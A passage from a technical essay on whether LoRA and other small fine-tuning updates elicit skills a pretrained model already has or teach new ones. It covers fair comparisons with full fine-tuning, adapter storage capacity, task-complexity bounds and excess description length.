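| Random GPT-2 beats no GPT-2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pretrained GPT-2 beats no GPT-2 | 6 | 6 |

The first row shows pretrained weights beating random ones, but they could have done so merely by distorting the signal less, because the second row shows that a frozen random network usually made forecasts worse than using no network. The third row is better evidence that GPT-2 contributed something, especially on unseen data. On NASDAQ share prices, removing GPT-2 raised the squared error from 0.735 to 1.854.

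Qiu and colleagues also trained a router that could send each piece of a time series through GPT-2 or around it. On the unseen datasets, the router sent 65% to 84% of the pieces through GPT-2 when the model was pretrained, but only 14% to 26% when its weights were random. So the trained parts of the system came to rely on something GPT-2 had gained from pretraining.

Some of the benefit of using GPT-2 may come from its ability to process English rather than from forecasting skill. GPT-2 also received text naming the dataset and describing its background and statistics, and the forecasts were noticeably worse without this text, especially on unseen data. The simpler version probably had no way to use the text. Replacing GPT-2 with the much stronger Qwen-3 did not consistently help, which also counts against the simple view that better language models contain better forecasters.

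### Reusable features or a program in the input

Reprogramming's success has two competing explanations. The network may have already computed useful features, such as the positions of strokes, and the pattern only connected them to new labels. Or the pattern may have carried the program, and the frozen network only supplied many general-purpose nonlinear operations to run it. Reprogramming would be a form of elicitation only under the first explanation. Since both are possible without changing any weights, freezing the weights can't establish step 2 of the inference, that the update could not have carried the skill.

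Elsayed and colleagues' results don't settle whether the pattern reuses the network's features or acts as a program itself. The failures of most untrained networks favour reusable features, while the results with shuffled digits and the untrained ResNet V2 50 favour a program in the pattern. A more decisive experiment would shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys the features, and then train a new pattern for the shuffled network. If accuracy stayed high, the features could not have been necessary. If it collapsed, bad scaling would be a less likely reason than it is for ordinary random weights.

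For Time-LLM on Tan and colleagues' datasets, a third explanation is that the trained layers at either end could do the forecasting by themselves, so the system needed neither Llama's features nor its flexibility. Jin and colleagues' own results are weak evidence for this. DLinear, a simple model based on linear layers, came within about 5% of Time-LLM's squared error on electricity use and on one of the transformer-temperature datasets.

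The step that maps the network's output to new classes therefore needs its own test. Elsayed and colleagues fixed their label table before training and chose the labels arbitrarily, so the table contained no information about digits. Many newer methods fit the table to the task. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) describes several, including frequency-based tables, which match each new class to a label the network often gives it, and Bayesian ones, which use a matrix of probabilities linking every old label to every new class. *You Only Reprogram Once* (2026) describes a method that uses the network's complete output instead of just its top label.

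Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, separate the two contributions mathematically. For any set of m examples, they count the sequences of old labels that the network can produce as the input transformation varies, and the ways the table can relabel each sequence. The number of different answer sheets the whole system can produce is at most the product:

answer sheets ≤ reachable label sequences × relabelings per sequence

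The sum of the two factors' logarithms limits how many examples the system needs to learn reliably. With a fixed table, the second factor is 1, so all the flexibility is in the input. If the network actually produces 20 labels and the table may assign any of ten answers to each, there are 10²⁰ possible tables, or about 66 bits.

An experimenter can measure how much the table contributes by running the task with a trained pattern and an arbitrary table, with a blank border and a fitted table, and with both fitted. Matching ten classes one-to-one with ten of ImageNet's 1,000 labels takes only about 100 bits, far too few to describe how to read handwriting. If a blank border and a fitted table were enough for high accuracy on new digits, the network must already have separated the digits. The same conclusion doesn't follow with a large trained output layer, because that layer can learn much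 of the task itself.

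## Making the comparison with full fine-tuning fair

A comparison between restricted and full fine-tuning can mislead if the full run is badly tuned. Poor adapter settings can also make restricted fine-tuning fall short when it could have matched full fine-tuning. Even two well-tuned runs can look equal because the test was too easy or too short to separate them.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

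In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines tried to establish when LoRA and full fine-tuning perform equally well. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with both methods, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. The supervised training data were instructions with answers and worked reasoning problems. They measured the loss, which is lower when the model gives the right tokens higher probability, instead of scoring sampled answers.

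High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had similar learning curves. Adapters of lower rank kept up at first but then fell behind, and lower ranks tended to do so sooner. Thinking Machines concluded that LoRA matches full fine-tuning under two conditions:

1. The adapter covers all layers, especially their feedforward parts, which hold most of a model's parameters.
2. The number of trained parameters exceeds the amount of information the training has to add.

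If an adapter has enough capacity to store everything the model could learn from the training data, it will probably match full fine-tuning whether or not the model already had the skill. A match in that case is therefore weak evidence of a latent skill.

### A separate learning rate for each method

Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Preliminary evidence suggested a ratio of about 15 for short runs. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a ratio of about 33 on nine models and four commercial datasets. Using the same rate for both methods therefore puts one at a disadvantage, and because the ratio varies, a fair comparison requires a separate learning-rate search for each method.

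O'Neill and colleagues first fully fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter model at 2.6 times the learning rate their own rule recommended. Its loss came within 0.003 of LoRA's only after they lowered the rate. If they had kept the original rate, they might have concluded that LoRA was better.

*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to compare methods at a single learning rate. It compares LoRA with variants such as PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the largest components of the pretrained matrix. The table gives Gemma-3-1B's percentage accuracy on mathematics problems.

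| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.002 | 13.3 | 9.6 |

PiSSA leads by more than four points at the lowest learning rate shown and trails by nearly four at the highest. When each method uses its best rate, the difference is 0.2 points. Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on LoRA methods and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports a larger gap at a very low rate, where one variant beat plain LoRA by 11 points on GSM8K. It attributes the gap to plain LoRA's updates being too small for it to learn properly.

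A plot of score against learning rate usually shows whether the search range was too narrow. If a method scores best at the edge of the range, a learning rate outside it may score higher. The search should extend until the score gets worse on both sides of the best learning rate. It should also use problems kept separate from the final test and give each method the same number of tuning attempts.

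### Layers, batch size and training length

Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices in GPT-3, and many later researchers did the same. Thinking Machines found that this choice can cause a shortfall independent of the adapter's size. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feedforward matrices, although both had about 250 million parameters. Adding attention adapters to the feedforward ones did not improve results further. An experimenter should therefore move the adapter or put it on every matrix before blaming a shortfall on a lack of capacity.

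Batch size is the number of examples in each training step. In one experiment with 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that larger batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and that raising the rank didn't help. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, trained Llama-2-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples and tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size. Batch size alone still changed accuracy by more than ten points. Two LoRA variants, PiSSA and MiLoRA, each outperformed the other at the kind of batch size its inventors had used.

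Changing the batch size also changes the number of steps. One pass through 10,000 examples takes about 312 steps with batches of 32, but 39 with batches of 256. Lee and Lee therefore repeated their comparison with the number of steps held constant. Batch size still mattered, though they could not rule out an effect of the number of steps. A fair comparison requires trying several batch sizes for each method and reporting whether the number of examples or the number of steps was equalised.

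Low-rank adapters fall behind full fine-tuning only after they have learned for a while, so stopping early would make the two methods look equally good. But O'Neill and colleagues found that after about two passes through the data, loss on held-out examples rose, answer quality stopped improving, and the models got worse at following general instructions. Plotting both methods over the whole run shows whether the gap is stable, and a separate validation set can determine when to stop each one.

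### How much information RL provides

Thinking Machines also compared the methods under RL, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. With Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-one adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise. They had expected this because the rewards contain little information.

Their argument applies to policy-gradient methods, which update the model using its own scored answers. The update from one answer is

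G = S · Adv

S is the change to the parameters that would make the answer more likely. Adv, the advantage, measures how much better the answer's reward was than the average for that problem. The model determines S without knowing the reward, so only Adv can carry new information about the reward function R. This limits the information in the update:

I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv) ≤ log₂ B

Here I is the information that G gives about R, H is entropy, and B is the number of values the advantage can take. With two values, the limit is one bit per answer, which Morris and colleagues also use. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so they estimated a maximum of 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. A rank-one adapter on that model has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten for every bit.

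These numbers explain the match without assuming that Llama could already solve the problems. As with BERT's biases on RTE, the limit on learning comes from the data, here the rewards, rather than from the adapter. Thinking Machines note that other RL algorithms might extract more from each attempt. The actual amount can also be much smaller. A model that never earns a reward learns nothing, because the advantage is always zero.

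Other researchers have found that rank does matter under RL. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, report that rank-one adapters severely limited reasoning. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), high-rank adapters collapsed, even with larger batches. That paper attributes the collapse to the combination of rank, learning-rate schedule, sampling and training length rather than to a universal limit on rank. An experiment that varies rank but keeps a single training recipe can't distinguish a lack of capacity from a poor recipe.

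### Output heads and the parameter count

Researchers who adapt a model for classification often train a new output head along with the adapter, but they may count only the adapter's parameters. In RoBERTa-Base, a rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices has 294,912 parameters. The model's usual two-class head, which includes a hidden layer, has 592,130, so a count without it would miss two-thirds of the trained parameters.

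A model's saved list of trainable parameters shows whether the count includes the head. The experimenter should also train the head alone, as Ben-Zaken and colleagues did for BERT, to measure how much of the score it can produce without the adapter. If the head alone closes most of the gap, the result is weak evidence about the adapter.

### Tests that cannot show a gap

Small training sets can make unequal methods look equal. On a task based on clinical notes, Baseten (2025), the company where O'Neill and colleagues work, found that most ranks matched full fine-tuning at every dataset size. Ranks 1 and 4 kept up on the smaller datasets but began to fall behind at 30,000 examples. Repeating a comparison with more data shows whether the methods still match, although fitting the largest datasets may require knowledge that pretraining did not supply.

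A benchmark can also be too easy. If two models score 98% on 500 problems, each has missed only ten, which leaves little room for either to improve. Harder problems help, and so does measuring loss, which can differ even when both models answer correctly. But lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers. O'Neill and colleagues found that loss ranked models reasonably well within a single training recipe but not across model families, so a comparison should also include task scores.

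The untuned model's score needs as much care as the other two. Suppose full fine-tuning scores 80% and the adapter 76%. If a poor prompt holds the untuned model to 20%, the adapter appears to recover 93% of the gap. If a better prompt raises the untuned score to 60%, the same adapter recovers 80%. The gap has shrunk from 60 points to 20, so most of the apparent gain from fine-tuning came from fixing the prompt. Missing or wrongly formatted answers are a sign that the untuned score may be too low, as with the boxed answers in Sinii and colleagues' experiment. To avoid this, researchers can choose the untuned model's prompt on validation problems, add a few worked examples where they help, and read some of the model's failures. The conflicting baselines in the 13-parameter study show why every score should be reported with its exact setup.

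If the test problems appeared in pretraining, a small update may help the model recall memorised answers, which the experimenter may mistake for a latent ability to solve problems. A sharp drop in score on reworded or newly written problems suggests memorisation. All three scores on the final test should come from problems written after the model's training data ended. Thinking Machines chose Llama for their main mathematics experiments partly because Qwen's pretraining included data known to improve its mathematics, which made it harder to measure what RL had added.

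### Testing for equality

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning of a small image model scored 0.001 lower than an adapter, plus or minus 0.151. The adapter scored 0.612 on a scale from 0 to 1. Full fine-tuning could therefore be about 0.15 better or worse, which is too wide a range to support the paper's claim that the adapter matches full fine-tuning. The researchers did train every model with three random seeds, and the repeats overturned an earlier conclusion they had drawn from one seed.

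To show that two methods are equivalent, an experimenter first chooses the largest difference that would not matter. Suppose the untuned model scores 60% and full fine-tuning 80%, and the claim is that an adapter recovers at least 90% of the gap. The adapter may then fall short by at most 2 points. On 1,000 test problems, the results are:

| | Adapter right | Adapter wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning right | 740 | 60 |
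| Full fine-tuning wrong | 50 | 150 |

The adapter scores 79%, one point below full fine-tuning. Because both models answered the same problems, the uncertainty comes from the 110 on which they differ. If b is 60, c is 50 and n is 1,000, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √109.9 / 1,000 ≈ 1.05 percentage points

The observed difference is less than one standard error, so an ordinary test finds no significant difference. Equivalence at the usual 5% level requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within 2 points of zero. The interval runs from −0.7 to 2.7 points (1.0 ± 1.645 × 1.05), so the experiment has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. If the other two scores were exact, the adapter could be recovering as little as 86% of the gap.

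The interval would fit inside the margin with about 3,000 problems if the pattern of answers stayed the same. The test would need about 6,800 problems to have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the true shortfall is one point. These calculations cover only the variation that comes from the choice of test problems. Another training run might give different scores, so the experimenter should repeat both methods with several seeds.

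Many small comparisons can also reveal a difference that is hard to detect in just one. O'Neill and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning 72 times, each time using the same model, dataset and batch size for both methods. LoRA recovered a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss, but full fine-tuning did at least as well in all 72 comparisons, so the small gap is probably real.

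### Does subliminal learning depend on rank?

A dispute over subliminal learning shows how training settings can produce an apparent effect of rank. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, instructed a model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 10,000 of these sequences, without the instruction. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it often named the one from the instruction.

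The effect rose with rank and then fell. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was an artifact of LoRA. But their results also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction given before a conversation. The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers that mentioned wolves when training and testing used the same system prompt. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

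| System prompt | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 17.9 |
| Empty | 13.1 | 19.9 | 16.0 | 11.4 |

With the first prompt, rank 2 seems too small to transfer the trait. With the second, it transfers the trait strongly.

Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank, but the low ranks needed higher ones. When *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256 for all four animals tested.

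The scaling factor α/r explains why. A LoRA update of rank r is the sum of r rank-one terms, and Thinking Machines showed that each term has the same expected size after the first training step. If α is constant, dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the size of the first update doesn't depend on rank. If α equals r, as in the subliminal-learning experiments, the terms are added without averaging, so at the same learning rate the expected first update at rank 2 is 1/128 as large as at rank 256.

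Tuning removed the rise at low ranks but not the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* still found stronger transfer with LoRA in three settings, and no transfer with full fine-tuning on 25,800 number sequences. The amount of data and how the trait was measured may account for some of this. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) used 100,000 sequences to compare ranks in Qwen3-VL, which takes both images and text as input, and measured the probability of the trait's answer directly. The answer became about 48 times more likely at rank 8 and 31 times more likely at rank 256. Sampled answers may not show such a rise if the starting probability is very low. In a test with generated images, cats also appeared more often with models fully fine-tuned on the cat data than with the original model.

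Transfer seems to weaken at high ranks in some setups, but the evidence no longer supports the claims that very low ranks prevent it or that it occurs only with LoRA.

### Equal scores from different changes

Even after a fair comparison, two models with equal scores may have changed in different ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, examined the weight matrices of models trained with each method. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

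W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to an input direction vᵢ and adds to an output direction uᵢ, with a strength σᵢ called its singular value. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the strongest directions in each fine-tuned matrix with all the directions in the pretrained one. If y is a direction after fine-tuning and the xᵢ are the pretrained directions, y is an intruder dimension when

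maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and ε is a chosen threshold. An intruder dimension is therefore a direction that does not closely resemble any single direction in the pretrained matrix.

LoRA introduced intruder dimensions into RoBERTa-Base and Llama 2, while full fine-tuning almost never did. This was true even on six classification tasks where both methods gave RoBERTa the same accuracy, so matching scores don't mean that the adapter had found a smaller version of the full update. In Llama 2, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to at least 256 but were absent from a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics.

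Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting as RoBERTa's loss on pretraining text. Across LoRA runs with different learning rates, forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the number of intruder dimensions, while accuracy on the new task had no clear relation to either. LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but it caused more at high learning rates. Adapters with the same task accuracy could also cause very different amounts of forgetting depending on α.

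To test whether intruder dimensions caused the forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, reducing these dimensions to 30% of their original strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. So most of the intruder dimensions' strength was unnecessary for the task but still damaged what the model had learned in pretraining.

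The damage built up as RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in a row. LoRA lost earlier skills faster than full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. The output head was retrained for each task before testing, so outdated heads can't explain the loss. But *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found nearly the same forgetting at ranks 1 to 32 when the tasks changed the model in very different directions. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts how strong an update must be before an intruder appears, and its predictions were correct to within a factor of two for 82% of layers. Using them to limit the update in each layer cut forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model without hurting its task score.

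To find out whether two methods did the same thing, an experimenter should therefore also measure loss on general text and scores on unrelated tasks. Intruder dimensions alone don't show that LoRA taught the model something new. A direction that mixes 4,096 perpendicular pretrained directions equally has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each, so it counts as an intruder even though it consists entirely of existing directions. *VeFA* (2025) similarly objects that a fall in cosine similarity need not mean the model has forgotten anything, and defines intruder dimensions relative to the whole space that the pretrained directions span.

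## Counting the information an adapter adds

A fair comparison can show that an adapter matches full fine-tuning, but the inference also needs step 2, the claim that the update could not have contained the skill. Testing that claim means comparing how many bits of information the update holds with how many the skill requires. Rank and parameter count are poor guides, because a parameter in one part of a network can store more than a parameter in another.

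### How much an adapter can store

A rank-one adapter, the smallest ordinary kind, has 3 million parameters on an 8-billion-parameter model. At 16 bits per parameter, that is 48 million bits. For their GSM8K experiments, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used MetaMath, an extended version of GSM8K's training set with 395,000 examples. A language model compressed the whole set to about 30 million bits. In principle, the adapter could therefore store every problem and solution in MetaMath and have more than a third of its space left over.

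Training cannot fill all that space. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much it can fill by training adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and knowledge of language cannot help compress it. If the adapted model can encode a sequence in 300 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 404. The adapter's capacity is the largest total it stores across training sets of different sizes. The table gives results for a model with 2.2 million parameters after 256,000 training steps.

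| What they trained | Trained parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2,215,000 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on feedforward matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Soft prompt of 190 vectors | 36,000 | 0.19 |

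Four of these updates have nearly the same number of parameters, but the best stores 16 times as much information as the worst. Of the three adapters among them, the one with the highest rank stores the least.

On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, rank-one adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 3-million-parameter adapter would hold 6 to 7.5 million bits. This reverses the earlier comparison, because the training set is now four or five times too large for the adapter to memorise in full. But the adapter could still hold five or six of the 151-kilobyte programs that were enough for strong performance on some tasks, so its size shows little more than that it hasn't memorised the whole dataset. The estimate is probably low, because the stored total was still rising when training stopped, and Tan and colleagues tested no model above 1.5 billion parameters.

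An adapter has this capacity to store arbitrary information even in an untrained network. On an untrained copy of the small model, a rank-16 adapter at first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the random output layer could not give any token a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues added one trainable number that scaled the output scores, the figure rose to 3.23, compared with 2.96 for the pretrained model with the same extra number.

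An adapter's capacity is also a poor predictor of how much it stores in ordinary training. The same researchers trained a 2.2-million-parameter adapter, which could hold about 4 million bits, on three-digit addition. SFT and RL both raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct from 77% to around 94%. The SFT adapter stored roughly 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and the RL adapter stored about 57. These figures exclude whatever the adapters learned about addition in general, which is what step 2 concerns.

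### The shortest program for a task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues start from the task instead of the adapter. They define C(T) as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on task T. C(T|θ) is the length of the shortest such program when it can also use a model's weights, θ. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T|θ)

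All three quantities depend on the chosen target score. On MRPC, a program that labels every pair of sentences a paraphrase scores 68%, so C(T) is tiny for a target score of 68%.

A small adapter or a short prompt shows that C(T|θ) is small. If C(T) is small too, the model contributed little, because a short program could have done the task without it. For example, Li and colleagues got an untrained LeNet to read handwritten digits with about 90% accuracy by training 290 coordinates. At 32 bits each, these are 9,280 bits, and a script that builds the network and regenerates the random parts from a seed might need another 3,000. C(T) is therefore at most about 12,000 bits. If a tiny adapter made a pretrained model read digits equally well, the model could have supplied no more than those 12,000 bits.

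For school mathematics in plain English, C(T) is presumably very large, since the program would have to interpret the question, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. Nobody can compute it, though, because task complexity generalises Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, and no algorithm can find that length for every string. A working program sets only an upper limit on C(T), but showing that I is large requires a lower limit, which means proving that no short program exists.

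One upper limit always applies, because a program can include the model:

C(T) ≤ C(T|θ) + K(θ) + constant

K(θ) is the length of the shortest description of the weights. Standard file compression reduces the weights of Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to about 400 billion bits, so C(T) for GSM8K could be anything up to roughly that size. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure I and rely on C(T|θ) alone. They assume that their tasks are complex without a model, which is plausible because the same methods almost entirely failed with untrained weights.

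### How short the programs are

To estimate C(T|θ), the researchers wrote each adapted model as a program consisting of a Python script and a file of stored data. Some programs stored a prompt with a few worked examples, some stored training examples and repeated the fine-tuning every time they ran, and some stored the weights of a trained adapter. The researchers compressed any text with the model, so text that the model already predicted well took up few bits. They treated Python and its libraries as part of the computer, so this code did not count toward a program's size.

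They then plotted each program's score against its length and drew a Pareto curve through the programs that no other program beat on one measure without doing worse on the other. For Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, programs with prompts made up the short end of the curve, programs with training data the middle, and programs with adapters the long end. Storing an adapter is often a wasteful way to record what fine-tuning added. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the same point about BitDelta, a 2024 method that compresses the changes from fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, that is still 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the mathematics training set.

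Without adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. The 4,358-bit program that raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2% is only 545 bytes long. Most of that is overhead from the script, which takes 2,832 to 3,704 bits for the methods that can produce programs this short, leaving roughly 650 to 1,500 bits for the examples. On English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

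Fifteen hundred bits are far too few to teach a system English and arithmetic from scratch. So for a GSM8K score of 72%, step 2 is about as well supported as it can be without a value for C(T). A program 275 times as long raised Olmo3-32B's score only to 78.4%, and the longest programs did not do much better.

The other pretrained models also needed long programs to reach their best scores. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as avoiding commas. SmolLM3's score on GSM8K levelled off only at 50 billion bits, the size of the whole model at 16 bits per parameter. A program that long stores a complete set of new weights. In principle, a program containing the 30 million bits of training data could repeat the training and arrive at the same weights. The researchers may have missed this shorter program because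 they tried different learning rates for the two kinds of program. The figure for SmolLM3 is therefore probably more than a thousand times too high.

After post-training, the later rounds of SFT and RL that turn a base model into an assistant, programs longer than about 10,000 bits no longer improved the scores much. The scores also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret the sharp drop in complexity to mean that post-training makes abilities from pretraining much easier to reach.

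However, the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems and exercises modelled on IFEval, and the researchers say this could explain part of the collapse. As with Tina, a skill that a tiny adapter brings out in an instruction-tuned model may have come from post-training rather than pretraining.

### Excess description length

Task complexity depends on the size of the finished program. Donoway and colleagues instead measure excess description length (EDL), the amount of useful information that training extracts from the data.

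They explain the method with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of questions with answers, while Bob has only the questions. Alice sends him the answers one at a time, encoding each with the model's current predictions. An answer to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so more probable answers take fewer bits. After each answer, both train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical and Alice never needs to send weights. The method is called prequential coding, from "predictive sequential".

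Some of the bits that Alice sends contain nothing that helps with new questions. To remove them, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the same number of new answers would cost under the finished model:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test

Here ℓ is the loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ under the model trained on the earlier answers, n is the number of answers, and L_test is the final model's average loss per answer on new questions.

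A small example shows how EDL can separate elicitation from teaching. Suppose every answer is one of eight equally likely codes, so an answer the model can't predict takes 3 bits to encode. In the elicitation case, the model can do the task but hasn't been shown which of eight ways of coding its answers the trainer wants, and one example is enough to show it. In the teaching case, the questions cover four unrelated facts, and the model has to see each fact once. Before training, the two cases look the same because every answer takes 3 bits to encode.

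In the teaching case, Alice has sent 6 bits after two facts. Half of the new questions still require 3 bits each and the rest require none, so the average is 1.5 bits and EDL is 6 − 2 × 1.5 = 3 bits. In the table, the first four examples cover the four facts and the next four repeat them.

| Examples | Elicitation: EDL | Elicitation: EDL per example | Teaching: EDL | Teaching: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
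| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 6.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 12 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.375 | 12 | 1.5 |

In the elicitation case, EDL per example falls from the start. In the teaching case, it rises until the model has seen every fact and then falls. When training draws examples at random, some facts repeat before others have appeared, which delays the peak. Donoway and colleagues calculate that, for K facts, the peak comes after about 1.8 × K examples.

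The subtraction also keeps memorised noise out of the count. Sending random yes-or-no labels for 2,500 examples takes 2,500 bits. Even if the model memorises them all, each new label still takes one bit to send, so EDL is 2,500 − 2,500 × 1 = 0.

A single yes-or-no label can carry more than one bit of information if it is surprising. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, and only one of them gives "yes" for a particular question. A "yes" answer then carries 3 bits and rules out the other seven rules. This is one way a single well-chosen example can be enough for elicitation.

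### Elicitation and teaching in trained models

*Bits That Count* reports that the two patterns appear in real models. According to a preview by Donoway and colleagues, the experiments used models including Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, on tasks including arithmetic and reasoning. As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily for elicitation but rose at first for teaching. When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero.

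The most convincing test changed what a model knew beforehand. Researchers first taught it a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, which turned a later task from teaching into elicitation and meant the task needed 10 to 100 times less information. This supports a causal link between prior knowledge and EDL, which comparing two unrelated tasks could not do. However, the test covers only skills that researchers deliberately taught. A skill partly learned in pretraining may give a curve between the teaching and elicitation patterns.

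Learning the answer format can blur these patterns, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the answer's tokens or teaching the format separately beforehand.

In the experiments on elicitation, adapters began to do clearly worse than full fine-tuning when EDL exceeded about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter. In teaching, the threshold was above 1 bit per parameter. For an adapter with 3 million parameters, that is 30,000 to 300,000 bits for elicitation and more than 3 million for teaching. *Bits That Count* concludes that such limits can predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning.

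The threshold for teaching is not far below the 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter that LoRA adapters stored in the memorisation experiments, so adapters may fall behind at that threshold because they run out of storage capacity. The threshold for elicitation is at least 20 times lower than that capacity, so a lack of storage is unlikely to explain why adapters fall behind there. Donoway and colleagues leave the cause open.

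### What the counts leave out

EDL depends on the training settings. In the elicitation example, the number of bits needed to encode an answer fell from 3 to zero after one example. With a lower learning rate, it might fall in ten equal steps, with the answers taking 3, 2.7, 2.4 bits and so on down to 0.3. EDL would then be 16.5 bits instead of 3, although the model knew just as much at the start. A badly tuned run can make elicitation look more like teaching, so comparisons between tasks need the same care with learning rates as comparisons between methods.

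The measure also assumes that Alice and Bob agree in advance on the questions, the training procedure and the random seed, so EDL doesn't count the information in them. This leaves out the information a trainer adds by picking especially revealing questions. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure for supervised fine-tuning and leave RL to later work.

Task complexity counts any seed or learning rate written into the final program, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't count the procedure that found the program, including the runs they rejected. This omission makes little difference for seeds and learning rates, because picking the best of N runs conveys at most log₂ N bits about the task, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 seeds. When Morris and colleagues chose among seven learning rates for each update size, the choice conveyed at most 2.8 bits. Their 13 trained parameters hold 208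 bits at 16 bits each, and supplying that much information through the choice of a seed would take about 2²⁰⁸ runs.

Choices that people make by thinking about the task can carry much more information. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), which uses description length to estimate how far a model has overfitted its test data, counts a written description at either 1 bit per character or 10 bits per word. The instruction "Solve the problem step by step and put the final answer in a box." has 65 characters and 14 words, so it counts as 65 or 140 bits. That is negligible beside an adapter that can store 6 million bits, but it is about a third to two-thirds of a 208-bit update. For the smallest updates, the experimenter should add the prompt, the answer format and the choice of matrices to the count. Making these choices beforehand on a different task avoids most of the problem, because choices made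 without reference to the new task can't contain information about it.

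## Repeating the test on an untrained network

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program for school mathematics, so counting bits can't by itself rule out that a small update carried the skill. A more direct approach is the random-initialization control, which applies the same restricted training to a network with the same architecture but random weights. This network has learned nothing beforehand, so anything it achieves must come from its architecture, the training data and the update.

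### How to run the control

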